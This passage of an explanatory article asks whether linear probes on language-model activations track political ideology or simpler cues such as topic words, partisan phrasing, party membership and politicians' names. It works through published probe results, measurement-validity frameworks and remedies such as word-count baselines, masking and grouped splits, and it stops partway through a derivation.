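# Do Ideology Probes Measure Ideology? Lexical Confounds, Control Tasks and Ground-Truth Scales

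## What an ideology probe is and what it is taken to show

An ideology probe is a simple statistical predictor that estimates a political position from the internal activity of a language model. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that writes text one word (or piece of a word) at a time, computing many thousands of intermediate numbers for each one. Researchers record some of these numbers while the model processes text by or about politicians, then train the probe to predict a party label or a left-right score from them. If the probe also works for politicians who were not in its training data, researchers usually conclude that the language model contains a representation of political ideology.

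In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) reported what they believed to be the first experiment of its kind, and wrote that their results suggest "a high-level linear representation of American political ideology" inside the models. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), a paper on reconstructing voting behaviour from demographic profiles, has since cited probing as a sign that ideological dimensions are "not merely surface-level text patterns but internally represented geometric structures".

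A probe will pick up whatever predicts its labels, though, and political data contain many predictors of ideology other than ideology itself, such as topic words, party membership, the identity of a well-known politician and voting records. A probe that relied on one of these could score just as well. The evidence on this is also narrow, since nearly all of it comes from United States politics and from open models (whose internals anyone can download and inspect) with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

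### How a probe works

An ideology probe takes as input an activation, the vector of numbers that a part of a language model produces while it processes a text. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. A toy model with only three might produce (0.2, −1.1, 0.7) for the prompt "a speech by Smith" and (0.3, 0.9, 0.6) for "a speech by Jones".

These models are built from stacked layers, each containing a set of attention heads that move information between words. In "Smith said that", a head could carry information about Smith forward to the word "that", where the model predicts the next word. The heads add their results to the residual stream, a running total that every later layer can read. Political probes take their input either from single heads or from the residual stream.

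A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights (0, 1, 0), the toy probe scores Smith at −1.1 and Jones at 0.9, which separates them correctly if Smith is a liberal and Jones a conservative. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so researchers in this field talk about a political direction or axis.

To find the weights, Kim and colleagues used ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large weights:

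$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \theta^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation for politician $i$, $y_i$ is that politician's true score, $\theta$ holds the weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters when several numbers in the activation are correlated. If two of them are nearly identical, ordinary regression may give them weights of 100 and −99, which fit the training data but predict badly on other data. Ridge regression will give each a weight of about 0.5.

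Cross-validation guards against a probe that has merely fitted its training examples. In the two-fold version, a researcher splits ten politicians into two groups of five, trains the probe on one group and tests it on the other, then swaps the groups and averages the two test scores.

When the target is a scale, the test score is often a Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. A value of 1 means the predicted and true scores put everybody in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. If a probe ranks five politicians correctly except for swapping two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9.

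For a two-way label such as party, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead. This is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two Republican tweets and two Democratic ones form four mixed pairs, and if the Republican tweet scores higher in three of them, the AUC is 0.75. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress and one probe for each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta. At layer 18 the AUC was 0.935. Because the label was party, the resulting scale is partisan, though it may also track other things.

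A good test score shows only that a label is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, caution that the probe may respond to something that merely correlates with the label, and that the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later parts of the model. They recommend using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model.

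### The lawmaker experiment

Kim and colleagues used DW-NOMINATE as their measure of each politician's ideology. Political scientists estimate this score for each member of the US Congress from recorded votes. Its first dimension runs from −1 to 1, usually interpreted as liberal to conservative.

Their sample was all 552 people with a score in the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021): 449 from the House of Representatives (including six non-voting delegates and eight changes of seat), 102 senators and the president. They chose this Congress because Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022 and so could cover the whole period. They applied the following procedure to each of three chat models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b.

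1. They wrote one prompt per politician. It asks for a statement by the named person, describes that person as a politician in the United States, and starts the answer for the model with "In 2019", the name once more, and "said that".
2. They fed each prompt to the model and recorded the activation of every attention head. All three models have 32 layers of 32 heads, so one prompt yields 1,024 activations, each of them 128 numbers long.
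3. They trained a separate ridge regression on each head, which gives 1,024 probes per model.
4. They split the politicians at random into two halves of 276, trained on one half, tested on the other, swapped, and averaged the two Spearman correlations.

The prompts differ only in the person's name. They contain no political text and mention no party, state or policy. Any difference between two activations must therefore come from the name and what the model learned to associate with it in training.

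The best single head reached a correlation of 0.854 in Llama, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Many heads in the middle layers reached around 0.8. When Kim and colleagues averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads, the correlations rose to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885.

Picking the best of 1,024 heads by their test scores slightly inflates the best score, but this can't matter much here, because the tenth-best heads still reach 0.837, 0.826 and 0.849. Averaging the top 512, half of each model's heads, gives between 0.842 and 0.863. The choice of penalty also makes little difference. For Llama, the best head's score stays between 0.818 and 0.854 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1,000. Probes trained on randomly shuffled scores reached only about 0.15. DW-NOMINATE can therefore be decoded from a large part of each model, which is good evidence that the information is widespread but doesn't show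 what the information is.

Kim and colleagues also tried more flexible probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer. The best of these scored 0.855 for Llama, 0.838 for Mistral and 0.872 for Vicuna. Compared with the linear probes, that is almost no gain for Llama, a small loss for Mistral and a gain of about 0.01 for Vicuna. Under their working definition, a concept has a linear representation if linear probes predict it accurately and non-linear probes do no better. The comparison supports calling the representation linear, as their title does, although a flexible probe with 128 inputs and 276 training examples overfits easily and may do no better for that reason alone. It does not show that the represented concept is ideology, because a party label could be just as linear.

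They themselves raised the objection that the models may simply have memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, since the prompt contains little besides a name and the scores are probably in the training data. To address this, they applied the trained probes to other material. They ran them word by word over essays that the models wrote on issues such as immigration and abortion, and also tested them on prompts that name news outlets. The readings on the essays looked sensible, but they left a systematic evaluation for later. They also steered the models by adding the probe directions to the activations, to see whether the writing would shift left or right.

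### From a score to a claim about ideology

Inferring from a correlation of 0.87 that a model represents ideology requires five premises. Kim and colleagues do not set them out in this form, but most of their tests bear on at least one of them.

1. The score is decodable: a probe predicts it from activations for people outside the training set. Without this, hardly anything remains. Even so, a failed probe does not show that the information is missing, as Barez and colleagues point out, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.
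2. Nothing simpler than ideology explains the decoding. If party labels or topic words would do the same work, the model still represents something political, and the probe still sorts Democrats from Republicans. The claim shrinks to one about party or topic.
3. The target scale measures ideology. If votes in Congress reflect other things as well, what stands is that the activations predict how members vote.
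4. The direction carries over to new material, such as other speakers, other kinds of text and other topics. If it doesn't, the probe has found facts about 552 people, and the result is closer to a lookup table than to an axis.
5. The model uses the information when it writes. If it doesn't, the information is there but idle, and it explains nothing about the model's own political output. The probe might still be a handy gauge. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected a model's hidden harmful behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, which makes a good alarm whether or not the model relies on that direction.

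Success on one of these does not make up for failure on another. For instance, if steering along a direction makes essays more conservative, that direction is not necessarily one for ideology, since a direction for Republican versus Democrat would probably have the same effect.

### Construct validity

Social scientists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users say it captures. For an ideology probe, this means asking whether the target scale measures ideology and whether something simpler explains the probe's success.

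Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels. The highest is the background concept, which covers all the meanings people attach to a word like "ideology". Below it are the systematised concept, which is the particular definition a researcher adopts, then the indicator, which is the procedure that produces numbers, and finally the scores themselves. On their account, measurement is valid when researchers can meaningfully interpret the scores in terms of the systematised concept. They insist that any such interpretation is a falsifiable claim that needs evidence.

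The lawmaker experiment fits this scheme well. The systematised concept is a position on the liberal-conservative axis in American politics, the indicator is DW-NOMINATE, and the scores are the 552 numbers. The probe adds a second indicator, which ridge regression has tuned to agree with DW-NOMINATE. This leaves two links to check, one from the activations to the vote-based score and one from that score to ideology. Cross-validation tests only the first, so even a perfect correlation would provide no further evidence that the vote-based score measures ideology.

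In the slides for their conference talk, Kim and colleagues illustrate the scale with views about policy: "economic equality" and "government intervention" for the left, and "deregulation" and "tax reduction" for the right. The probe was trained only on activations from names, paired with numbers that come from votes, so interpreting its scale in terms of policy views depends heavily on that link.

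Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought this way of thinking to computer science. They name political ideology among the things that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from something else. Validity for them is a matter of degree, and it has seven aspects, of which four matter most for probes:

- Content validity asks whether the measure covers what belongs to the concept and leaves out what doesn't. A score that rests on votes alone may miss parts of ideology that never come to a vote.
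- Convergent validity asks whether the measure agrees with other, already validated measures of the same thing. The 0.87 with DW-NOMINATE is evidence of this kind.
- Discriminant validity asks whether the measure tracks neighbouring concepts only as far as they are really related. An ideology probe ought to correlate with party. It ought not to be a party detector.
- Predictive validity asks whether the measure predicts relevant things that played no part in building it. Jacobs and Wallach separate this from prediction on held-out cases, which is all that cross-validation offers.

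One of their examples shows that a model can predict its target accurately without measuring what it is meant to measure. Some American healthcare programmes tried to find the patients with the greatest needs by using models that predicted future costs as a stand-in. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs because their access to care differed, and in one model only 18% of the patients picked for extra help were Black. Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have revealed this problem.

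Researchers in the field already draw on this standard. Kim and colleagues cite both works when they explain why they chose DW-NOMINATE, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models used as judges.

### Four rival readings

It is hard to judge whether a probe has missed ideology without defining the term. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, draw on 227 papers and describe ideology as a coherent system of ideas that a group shares and that stays stable across topics. A stance is a position on one target, such as border control. They also note that researchers in language processing use "ideology" for a side in a debate, a leaning on a left-right spectrum and party affiliation. Because the term is used this loosely, a probe for party affiliation can be called an ideology probe without the description being false.

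The objection that a probe may be detecting topic rather than ideology applies most to probes on real political text. Daffara and colleagues give "illegal aliens" as a phrase associated with conservative discourse, and they warn that methods built on such patterns risk reducing ideology to word frequencies. A probe on tweets could do well just by separating people who post about the border from people who post about the climate. The lawmaker prompts contain no topic, so the objection is weaker for them. It may still apply, because a model that has just processed "said that" is about to produce a statement, and its activations could already reflect the statement's likely topic.

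On the identity reading, the probe predicts a politician's score from facts the model has stored with that person's name, such as home state, gender, office and famous allies. Testing on held-out politicians rules out memorisation of individual names by the probe, but the probe could still be using some combination of these facts to predict the score.

The voting-record reading is a broader version of the memorisation worry. A model's training data may include reports of how members voted, or their published scores, and a probe that recovers this information would predict DW-NOMINATE accurately. That accuracy would not show that the model has a general axis on which it also places other texts, such as an anonymous essay.

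Party alone could account for most of the headline numbers. In a hypothetical Congress with two equally large parties, where every Democrat's score lies to the left of every Republican's, a predictor that gives one value to all Democrats and another to all Republicans would have a Spearman correlation of $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.866, with the true scores. The 32-head ensembles scored between 0.864 and 0.885.

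A real probe gives everyone a slightly different value, which lowers the correlation that party alone can produce. If the probe separates the parties perfectly but orders the members of each party at random, the correlation drops to 0.75. More generally, it is $0.75 + 0.25r$, where $r$ is the average rank correlation inside the parties. An overall correlation of 0.87 would then imply an $r$ of about 0.48, or somewhat more if the probe puts a few members on the wrong side. On these simplified assumptions, the probes have picked up something beyond party, but party alone would account for most of the 0.87. To show how well a probe tells a moderate Democrat from a left-wing one, researchers have to report the correlation within each party.

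## Topic words, partisan phrases and party labels in text

The only political content in the lawmaker prompts was a name. Many tweets, speeches and news articles, by contrast, contain words that hint at the author's party. A lexical cue is a word or phrase whose presence alone predicts the label, such as a topic term, a slogan or a party name. Such cues become a lexical confound when they correlate with ideology in the data and a probe can score well by detecting them instead of ideology.

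Four kinds of cue matter most:

- Topic. This is the subject of a text, such as the border or the climate, whatever the author says about it.
- Partisan phrasing. People on opposite sides use different words for the same topic. In US Senate speeches, for example, "gay" has pointed to liberals and "homosexual" to conservatives. Daffara and colleagues list "pro-life" as a typical one-sided term.
- Party labels. These include the names of parties and politicians, and the handles and hashtags that stand for them. The name is often that of the other side, so a tweet that complains about "Democrats" probably comes from a Republican.
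- Source style. A senator's favourite sign-off, the towns in her state or a newspaper's standard way of opening a story can reveal who wrote a text. If the training data contain other texts by the same author, the probe has already seen the right label.

Source style has least to do with ideology. Partisan phrasing has most, and arguably belongs to it.

### A rule that uses only the topic

Suppose each party gives 500 speeches. The Democrats give 300 on climate, 100 on the border and 100 on other matters, and the Republicans give 100 on climate, 300 on the border and 100 on other matters. A rule that uses only the topic assigns climate speeches to the Democrats, border speeches to the Republicans, and the rest at random. On average, it classifies 300 + 300 + 100 of the 1,000 speeches correctly, or 70%.

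The rule's AUC is 0.74. Given one random speech from each party, it ranks the pair correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 12% of the time. In the other 28% of pairs, both speeches are on the same topic and tie, which counts as half correct. All speeches on the same topic tie, so the AUC within any one topic is 0.5. An overall AUC therefore depends mostly on comparisons between speeches on different topics.

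Published probes score well above 0.74, and broad topics alone probably can't explain that. With two topics, if each party devotes a share $p$ of its speeches to its own favourite, the topic-only rule has an AUC of $p$. An AUC of 0.935 would therefore require each party to devote 93.5% of its speeches to its own topic. Such a split is more plausible for narrow subjects, such as a particular bill or a hashtag campaign, and in real text, phrasing, party labels and style also help distinguish the parties.

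### Tam's probe on congressional tweets

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used the same model as *The Neutral Mask*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the same 190,491 congressional tweets, dating from September 2016 to February 2023. Tam first showed the model one tweet at a time and asked for the author's party. It answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a logistic regression on the residual stream at each layer. At layer 18 the resulting direction separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, or 0.935 in cross-validation, the same figure as in *The Neutral Mask*.

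A simpler direction, running from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one, reached only 0.715. Tam suggests that partisanship must therefore occupy more than one dimension. It may, but a single direction could also explain the gap, because a difference of means ignores correlations among the 4,096 numbers in each activation. If the two groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and roughly normal distributions, the best separating direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_R - \mu_D)$, where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ are the two averages, and it can do far better than $\mu_R - \mu_D$. Lexical confounds are a concern here because logistic regression can combine many weak cues, each of which might be a topic or a slogan.

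The 64.4% and 0.935 figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an accuracy and the second an AUC. Tam points out that many tweets carry no partisan signal, such as Rand Paul's annual Festivus greetings, and that these hurt accuracy more than AUC. By a rough calculation, this effect explains only part of the gap. If a share $q$ of each party's tweets carries no signal and gets a middling score, and the probe classifies the rest perfectly, accuracy is $1 - q/2$ and AUC is $1 - q^2/2$. An AUC of 0.935 then implies a $q$ of about 0.36 and an accuracy of about 82%, still far above 64.4%.

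So the probe does extract something missing from the model's answers, and Tam concludes that the model encodes much more partisan signal than those answers show. The extra signal could also come from the labels. In five-fold cross-validation, each probe trains on about 150,000 tweets labelled with the author's party, enough to learn which subjects, hashtags and authors go with which party in this dataset. The model had no such training when Tam asked it directly. A program that only counts words would have the same advantage as the probe if it were trained on the same tweets.

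Three checks could separate these explanations, and Tam reports none of them:

- There is no word-count baseline, so nobody can say how much of the 0.935 a classifier would get from the words of the tweets without any language model.
- There is no masking of party names or handles. A 2021 tweet in the data by the Democrat Bob Casey begins "Republicans in Congress", and one by the Republican Mike Crapo begins "Democrats continue to push". Neither is hard to classify.
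- There is no grouped split that keeps all tweets by one member on the same side of the line between training and test. Congress has 535 voting members, so the average member would have contributed around 350 tweets. With random folds, about 280 of these would be in the training data whenever the probe meets one of the others.

These omissions don't show that the probe is lexical. Tam offers some evidence against it, because the early layers might be expected to do well if vocabulary were enough, yet the AUC in layers 0 to 4 is only 0.53 to 0.70. Tam attributes those scores to surface lexical cues, and the AUC passes 0.92 only at layer 14. However, the early scores can't replace a word-count baseline. Tam saved the activation at each tweet's last token (the last piece of text the model processes) for the later analysis, and the probes presumably used that activation too. If so, a low score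 in the earliest layers would mean that little information from the rest of the tweet had reached the last token yet.

Tam also analysed the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 64 out of 32,768). Of the ten features with the largest weights, five had a recognisable political theme. One activates on attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy, and the thirty tweets that activate it most are all Republican. Another activates on voting rights and the defence of democracy, and its top thirty are all Democratic. Tam thinks these features resemble "human-recognizable political talking points" more than low-level word statistics. But a talking point is a topic plus a set of phrases for it, and both are lexical cues. The features show that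 the model groups related wordings together, but not whether it places the tweets on a left-right scale.

Tam states that the direction is partisan and names ideology as a neighbouring concept for later work. Tam also prefers tweets to voting scores because tweets show how partisans talk. Slogans and topics are a legitimate part of the signal for that purpose, and they are a problem only when someone cites 0.935 as evidence of an ideological axis.

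### How far words go without a language model

Long before anyone probed a language model, researchers were classifying political speech by word counts, often with impressive results. *Language and Ideology in Congress* (2011) used the words in Senate speeches from eight Congresses to predict senators' ideological positions with 92% accuracy. Like a linear probe, its support vector machine looked for a boundary between two classes, but its inputs were words instead of activations. In *Vocabulary Choice as an Indicator of Perspective* (2010), Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier found that knowing whether a word occurs works as well as knowing how often, and that a small number of top words can be as effective as the whole vocabulary.

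In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026), three trained assistants rated 250 segments of about 800 words each. A measure that infers the speaker's party from word choice had a correlation of 0.819 with these ratings. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that read the segments and scored them directly, reached 0.92. Reading in context improves agreement with the raters, but word choice alone produces most of it.

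The same paper also tests an older method, which learns to predict legislators' DW-NOMINATE scores from the two-word phrases in their floor speeches. On congressional speech its predictions reached a correlation of 0.85, about the same as the best single attention heads in the lawmaker experiment. The comparison is loose, since the older method used whole speeches and the two studies use different kinds of correlation. Still, a table of phrase counts contains no representation of ideology, so a correlation of this size with DW-NOMINATE evidently doesn't require one. On the television segments the correlation was only 0.225, because the method had learned how members of Congress talk in Congress.

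Words go less far when the speakers aren't politicians. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models can tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on Debate.org and Reddit. They report macro F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the two classes, for which guessing gives about 0.5:

| Classifier, on single texts | Debate.org | Reddit |
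|---|---|---|
| Best conventional classifier, trained on labels | 0.612 | 0.579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked directly | 0.619 | 0.534 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.647 | 0.624 |

Conventional classifiers score within 0.05 of GPT-4o, and on Reddit they outperform the model that Tam probed. All of these scores are far below what results on congressional tweets would suggest. Politicians write to be recognised as members of their party, so a probe trained on their tweets has an unusually easy task.

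Topic makes a large difference here too. After combining each user's texts, GPT-4o reached 0.742 on Debate.org arguments about religion and 0.698 on science, and it did worse on sports, music and films. But Lee and colleagues also have evidence that GPT-4o uses more than word frequency. They ranked words by how confident GPT-4o was about the texts that contain them. Some of the top words, such as "Taylor Swift", come disproportionately from one party, but many, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", are about equally common in both. A word that both sides use equally often cannot by itself indicate the side, so GPT-4o must infer it from the rest of the text, which may state a position on abortion or may just contain "pro-life". The result is evidence against a pure topic explanation and is compatible with one based on phrasing.

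Party labels affect even the judgements that researchers treat as the truth. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, examined 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had rated left, centre or right. A language model scored each article's sentiment towards each topic. Chatterjee then estimated how this sentiment affects the rating, adjusting for which topics are present. The method predicts both sentiment and rating from the topics, then relates the residuals. Among the 20 most common topics, six had a significant effect on the ratings of the experts and of all three language-model annotators. These were healthcare and five parties or politicians (Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Republican Party and the Democratic Party). The three largest topics (elections, politics and presidential elections) had no significant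 effect for any annotator.

Chatterjee also found that models without special training exaggerate these effects roughly two- to threefold compared with the experts. Labelling text with such a model is much cheaper than hiring experts, but a probe trained on those labels would learn to give too much weight to warm words about Trump.

### What happened when the government changed

The best example of a lexical confound in political text comes from speeches in the Canadian Parliament. In *Computational Identification of Ideology in Text*, Riabinin (2009) used party as a stand-in for ideology and classified members from their speeches with up to 98% accuracy. Hirst, Riabinin and Graham (2010) then argued, in *Party status as a confound in the automatic classification of political speech*, that such classifiers mainly detect which side is in government.

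They started with the Parliament of 1997 to 2000, in which the Liberals governed and the conservative parties sat in opposition. They joined all the speeches of each member into one document and trained a support vector machine on the words. They later repeated this for the Parliament of 2006 to 2008, with a Conservative government and the Liberals in opposition. For the English texts the accuracies, in per cent, were as follows:

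| Words used | 1997–2000, question period | 1997–2000, debates | 2006–2008, question period | 2006–2008, debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except rare words | 96.9 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 72.3 |
| Also without the 500 most frequent | 92.9 | 79.6 | 83.5 | 73.2 |
| Always guessing the larger side | 65.5 | 65.5 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

The words behind the 96.9% don't look very ideological. The strongest signs of a Liberal were "hon" and "member", because ministers answer a question by addressing "the hon. member". The strongest signs of a conservative were "prime", as in "Prime Minister", and "why". Question period consists largely of hostile questions from the opposition to ministers, so the classifier could do well by telling questions from answers. After the Conservatives took power, several words switched parties. "Prime" now marked the Liberals, while "we", "bloc" and "québécois", which had marked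 the Liberals when they governed, now marked the Conservatives.

Hirst and colleagues then trained the classifier on one Parliament and tested it on the other. If it had learned ideology, it should lose some accuracy because the issues had changed, but still beat the baseline. If it had learned to tell government from opposition, it should fail, and might even mistake Liberals for conservatives. They report that performance "completely disintegrates". They also found that putting opposition parties with conflicting ideologies into one class usually did little harm to performance. Both results fit their explanation much better than the ideological one.

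Words can still carry ideology. With the most frequent words removed, the Liberals' vocabulary leaned towards housing and social issues, and the conservatives' towards taxpayers and the military. A later version, *Text to ideology or text to party status?* (Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues, 2014), also studied the European Parliament, which has no government and opposition in this sense. The classification there was more ideological.

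For some speakers, at least, partisan language depends a good deal on who is in power. Dutta and colleagues found that eight yes-or-no features explain 73% of the variance in GPT-4o's partisanship scores for US television news. Six of them record whether a segment supports, criticises or blames one of the parties, and these six account for nearly all of that explanatory power. The average score for the cable channel MSNBC fell from 46.1 in 2013–2016 to 34.3 in 2017–2020, on a scale where 0 is strongly liberal, and the channel became more moderate after Joe Biden's election. Fox News became more conservative regardless of who held office.

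Tam's tweets span the Trump and Biden presidencies, and one of the probe's strongest features responds to attacks on the administration. Pooling the two periods weakens this cue, since attacks on the White House come mainly from Democrats before January 2021 and from Republicans afterwards, but doesn't remove it, because a tweet that attacks an administration usually makes clear which one. The Canadian test could easily be repeated here by training a probe only on tweets from the Trump years and testing it on tweets from the Biden years. The probe should keep most of its AUC if it tracks ideology, but its AUC should drop sharply, perhaps below 0.5, if it mostly tracks attack and defence.

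### Baselines, masks, matched pairs and grouped splits

The easiest remedy is a word-count baseline, a classifier trained on the words alone with the same labels and the same split as the probe. It often uses TF-IDF weights, which multiply a word's frequency in a text by $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more than common ones like "the". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes such a baseline for several non-political concepts. Word patterns alone reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic language and for attempts to break a model's safety rules. They did less well on sentiment, where a negative word can be part of a positive phrase, such as "not bad".

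However, a fair comparison requires training the baseline on enough labelled texts. In the same paper, the score for toxicity was 0.904 with about 5,000 texts but 0.836 with 500. Even a probe that beats a well-trained baseline may still be lexical in a wider sense. Suppose the training tweets contain "illegal aliens" and a test tweet contains "unlawful migrants". The word counter cannot connect the two phrases, but the language model probably represents them similarly, so the probe classifies the tweet correctly. The probe has then recognised a way of talking about a topic, which doesn't require a left-right scale. To measure how much topic contributes, a researcher needs another baseline that predicts the party from topic labels alone, like the rule in the example above.

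Masking replaces words that might reveal party, such as party names, politicians' names, handles and hashtags, with a neutral placeholder before the model reads the text. The model can then use other cues instead. When Hirst and colleagues removed the 500 most frequent words, accuracy in the earlier question period fell only from 96.9% to 92.9%. Words like "congratulate" and "progress" still identified government members, and words like "resign" and "mismanage" identified the opposition. Lee and colleagues filtered out whole texts with explicit political content, and the models still inferred party well. A language model can also often guess a masked word from its surroundings. Daffara and colleagues describe signals of bias in grammar and implication, such as the passive in "mistakes were made", which no list of words will catch.

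Matched pairs hold the topic fixed. In the worked example, a researcher could keep 100 speeches per party on each topic. This leaves 600 of the 1,000 speeches, and the accuracy of the topic-only rule drops to 50%. But matching controls only for differences that the topic labels capture. If Republicans on the border talk about drug smuggling and Democrats about separated families, the parties still differ in subtopic. Party cues can remain even when speakers address the same subject. In the Canadian debates, members spoke on the same legislation and the classifier still reached 83.3% accuracy, with many words for attack and defence among its cues.

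Stricter designs keep the sentence fixed. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true, which face the same problem because true and false statements may differ in wording. It trains a probe on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applies it to controversial ones, such as a claim of massive fraud in the 2020 election, while the model plays a liberal or a conservative. The claim is worded identically in both conditions, so its vocabulary can't explain a difference in the probe's output. An ideology probe would be harder to test this way, because the instruction that sets the persona contains a political label and the probe could simply detect that label.

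Grouped splits control for source style by keeping the test outlets out of the training data. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly and colleagues (2020) warned that most news articles have the same label as their outlet, so a classifier may learn to recognise the outlet instead of the article's ideology. They built two versions of their dataset with the same test set of 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. In one version, the training data contain nothing from those outlets. In the other, the outlets' remaining 5,470 articles are added to the training and validation data. The difference between a classifier's test scores on the two versions estimates how much recognising the outlet helps.

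Hirst and colleagues criticised a 2007 study by Diermeier and colleagues that classified the most liberal and most conservative senators with up to 94% accuracy. Of the 50 senators in its test set, 44 also appeared in the training data, so the classifier may have learned how individual senators speak rather than their ideology. Accuracy on moderate senators was as low as 52%.

A grouped split removes only cues that are specific to a group. Hirst and colleagues used one document per member, so no speaker appeared in both training and test, yet they still got 96.9%, mostly from cues to parliamentary role. Splitting by speaker also leaves in slogans, because a whole party shares them. Hirst and colleagues exposed the confound by splitting on the variable they suspected, which was who was in government. The grouping has to match the suspected cue, so splits should be by author for style, by period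 for the party in power, and by topic for subject matter. Splitting by topic also bears on how far a direction carries over to new material.

### Is word choice part of ideology?

One objection to all four remedies is that they remove too much. People on the left and the right care about different things and use different words for them. A party that talks about climate three times as often as its rival reveals something about its ideology, and a measure that discards this information is worse. The remedies would therefore improve discriminant validity but reduce content validity.

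Media researchers treat a news source's choice of what to cover as a signal of its ideology. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) tests whether what a source chooses to report about pairs of people or organisations indicates whether it is on the left, in the centre or on the right. Dutta and colleagues attribute the neutrality of the three broadcast networks partly to topic, because about three-quarters of their airtime goes to crime and to miscellaneous subjects such as weather and sport, which are the least partisan categories on every channel. The main finding of *Language and Ideology in Congress*, that cultural references distinguish conservatives from liberals better than economic ones, also depends on vocabulary, and masking that vocabulary would have hidden it.

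Chatterjee treats the presence of a topic as a confounder, something that influences both the sentiment and the rating, and adjusts for it. But if an outlet covers immigration because of its ideology, its choice of topic is part of how it expresses that ideology, and adjusting for topic removes some of what a researcher wants to measure. Whether topic is a confounder or part of ideology depends on why the topic came up. A senator from Arizona, for example, may talk about the border because she is conservative or because her state borders Mexico.

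The objection seems right if the aim is to measure the slant of a text, where topic and phrasing should count. It is weaker as a defence of the claim that a model represents ideology, because ideology in that sense should stay stable across topics. It also doesn't cover cues such as naming the other party, which isn't an ideological position, or being in or out of office, since the Liberals did not become conservatives when they lost power.

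Researchers can also find out what a probe responds to without removing anything, by reporting its score on texts whose topic suggests the wrong party. In the worked example, these are the 100 Democratic speeches on the border and the 100 Republican speeches on climate. The topic-only rule gets all 200 wrong, but a probe that responds to the positions people take should get most of them right. The same test works for phrasing, with texts in which a Democrat quotes "illegal aliens" to condemn the term. Tam's tweets very likely contain hundreds of conflicts of both kinds, so this test would need topic labels but no new data.

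## Party membership and politicians' names

A text without topic words or slogans may still contain the speaker's name, which can reveal more about party than the rest of the text. *C-QUERI* (2025), a dataset of questions and answers from US congressional hearings, includes an attempt to predict a questioner's party from the question alone. The accuracy was 59%, eight points better than always guessing the larger party. It rose to 92% when the speakers' names were left in the text.

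The lawmaker experiment relied on names alone. The model was trained on a lot of text about Elizabeth Warren, for example, and its middle-layer activations for her prompt probably reflect some of it, including that she is a Democrat. If the model represents "Democrat" in much the same way for everyone, ridge regression can find a direction that separates the parties in one half of the sample, and this direction will also separate them in the other half. The probe was not fitted on the names in that second half, but the model had already encountered them in training.

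### Party, published score and views

At least three kinds of stored information would let a probe predict a DW-NOMINATE score from a name:

- The person's party. This puts Warren on the left but can't show whether she is to the left of another Democrat.
- The person's published score, or a reputation that amounts to much the same thing, such as news stories that call someone the most liberal senator. This can order the members of a party, but it is only a fact about particular people.
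- The person's views, such as support for background checks on gun buyers. A model that combines such views into an overall position represents something that deserves to be called ideology.

For most members all three lead to similar predictions, so a high correlation across the whole Congress can't tell them apart.

One way to start is to ask the model what it knows about each politician. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) sent a language model 20 requests per name about the leaders of Spain's three main parties. Separate sets of questions covered whether the model recognised the name, which party and role it gave, where it placed the person from 1 (left) to 10 (right), and which positions it attributed to them. The median scores for restrictiveness on immigration were 3, 6 and 10. Three party leaders are an easy case, but the same audit of all 552 American lawmakers would show for which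 of them the model can give only a party. If a probe ordered those members correctly within their party, something other than the knowledge the model can state would have to explain the result.

### What party alone can achieve

The following calculation comes from the definition of the Spearman correlation, not from any of the studies. It assumes two parties, with shares $p$ and $q$ of the members ($p + q = 1$), whose true scores do not overlap.

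1. Replace each true score with its rank, rescaled to run from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In a large Congress the ranks spread evenly over this range, which gives them a variance of 1/12.
2. The Democrats fill the stretch from 0 to $p$ and the Republicans the stretch from $p$ to 1. Their average ranks are $p/2$ and $(1+p)/2$, which are always 1/2 apart. This difference between the parties contributes a variance of $pq/4$.
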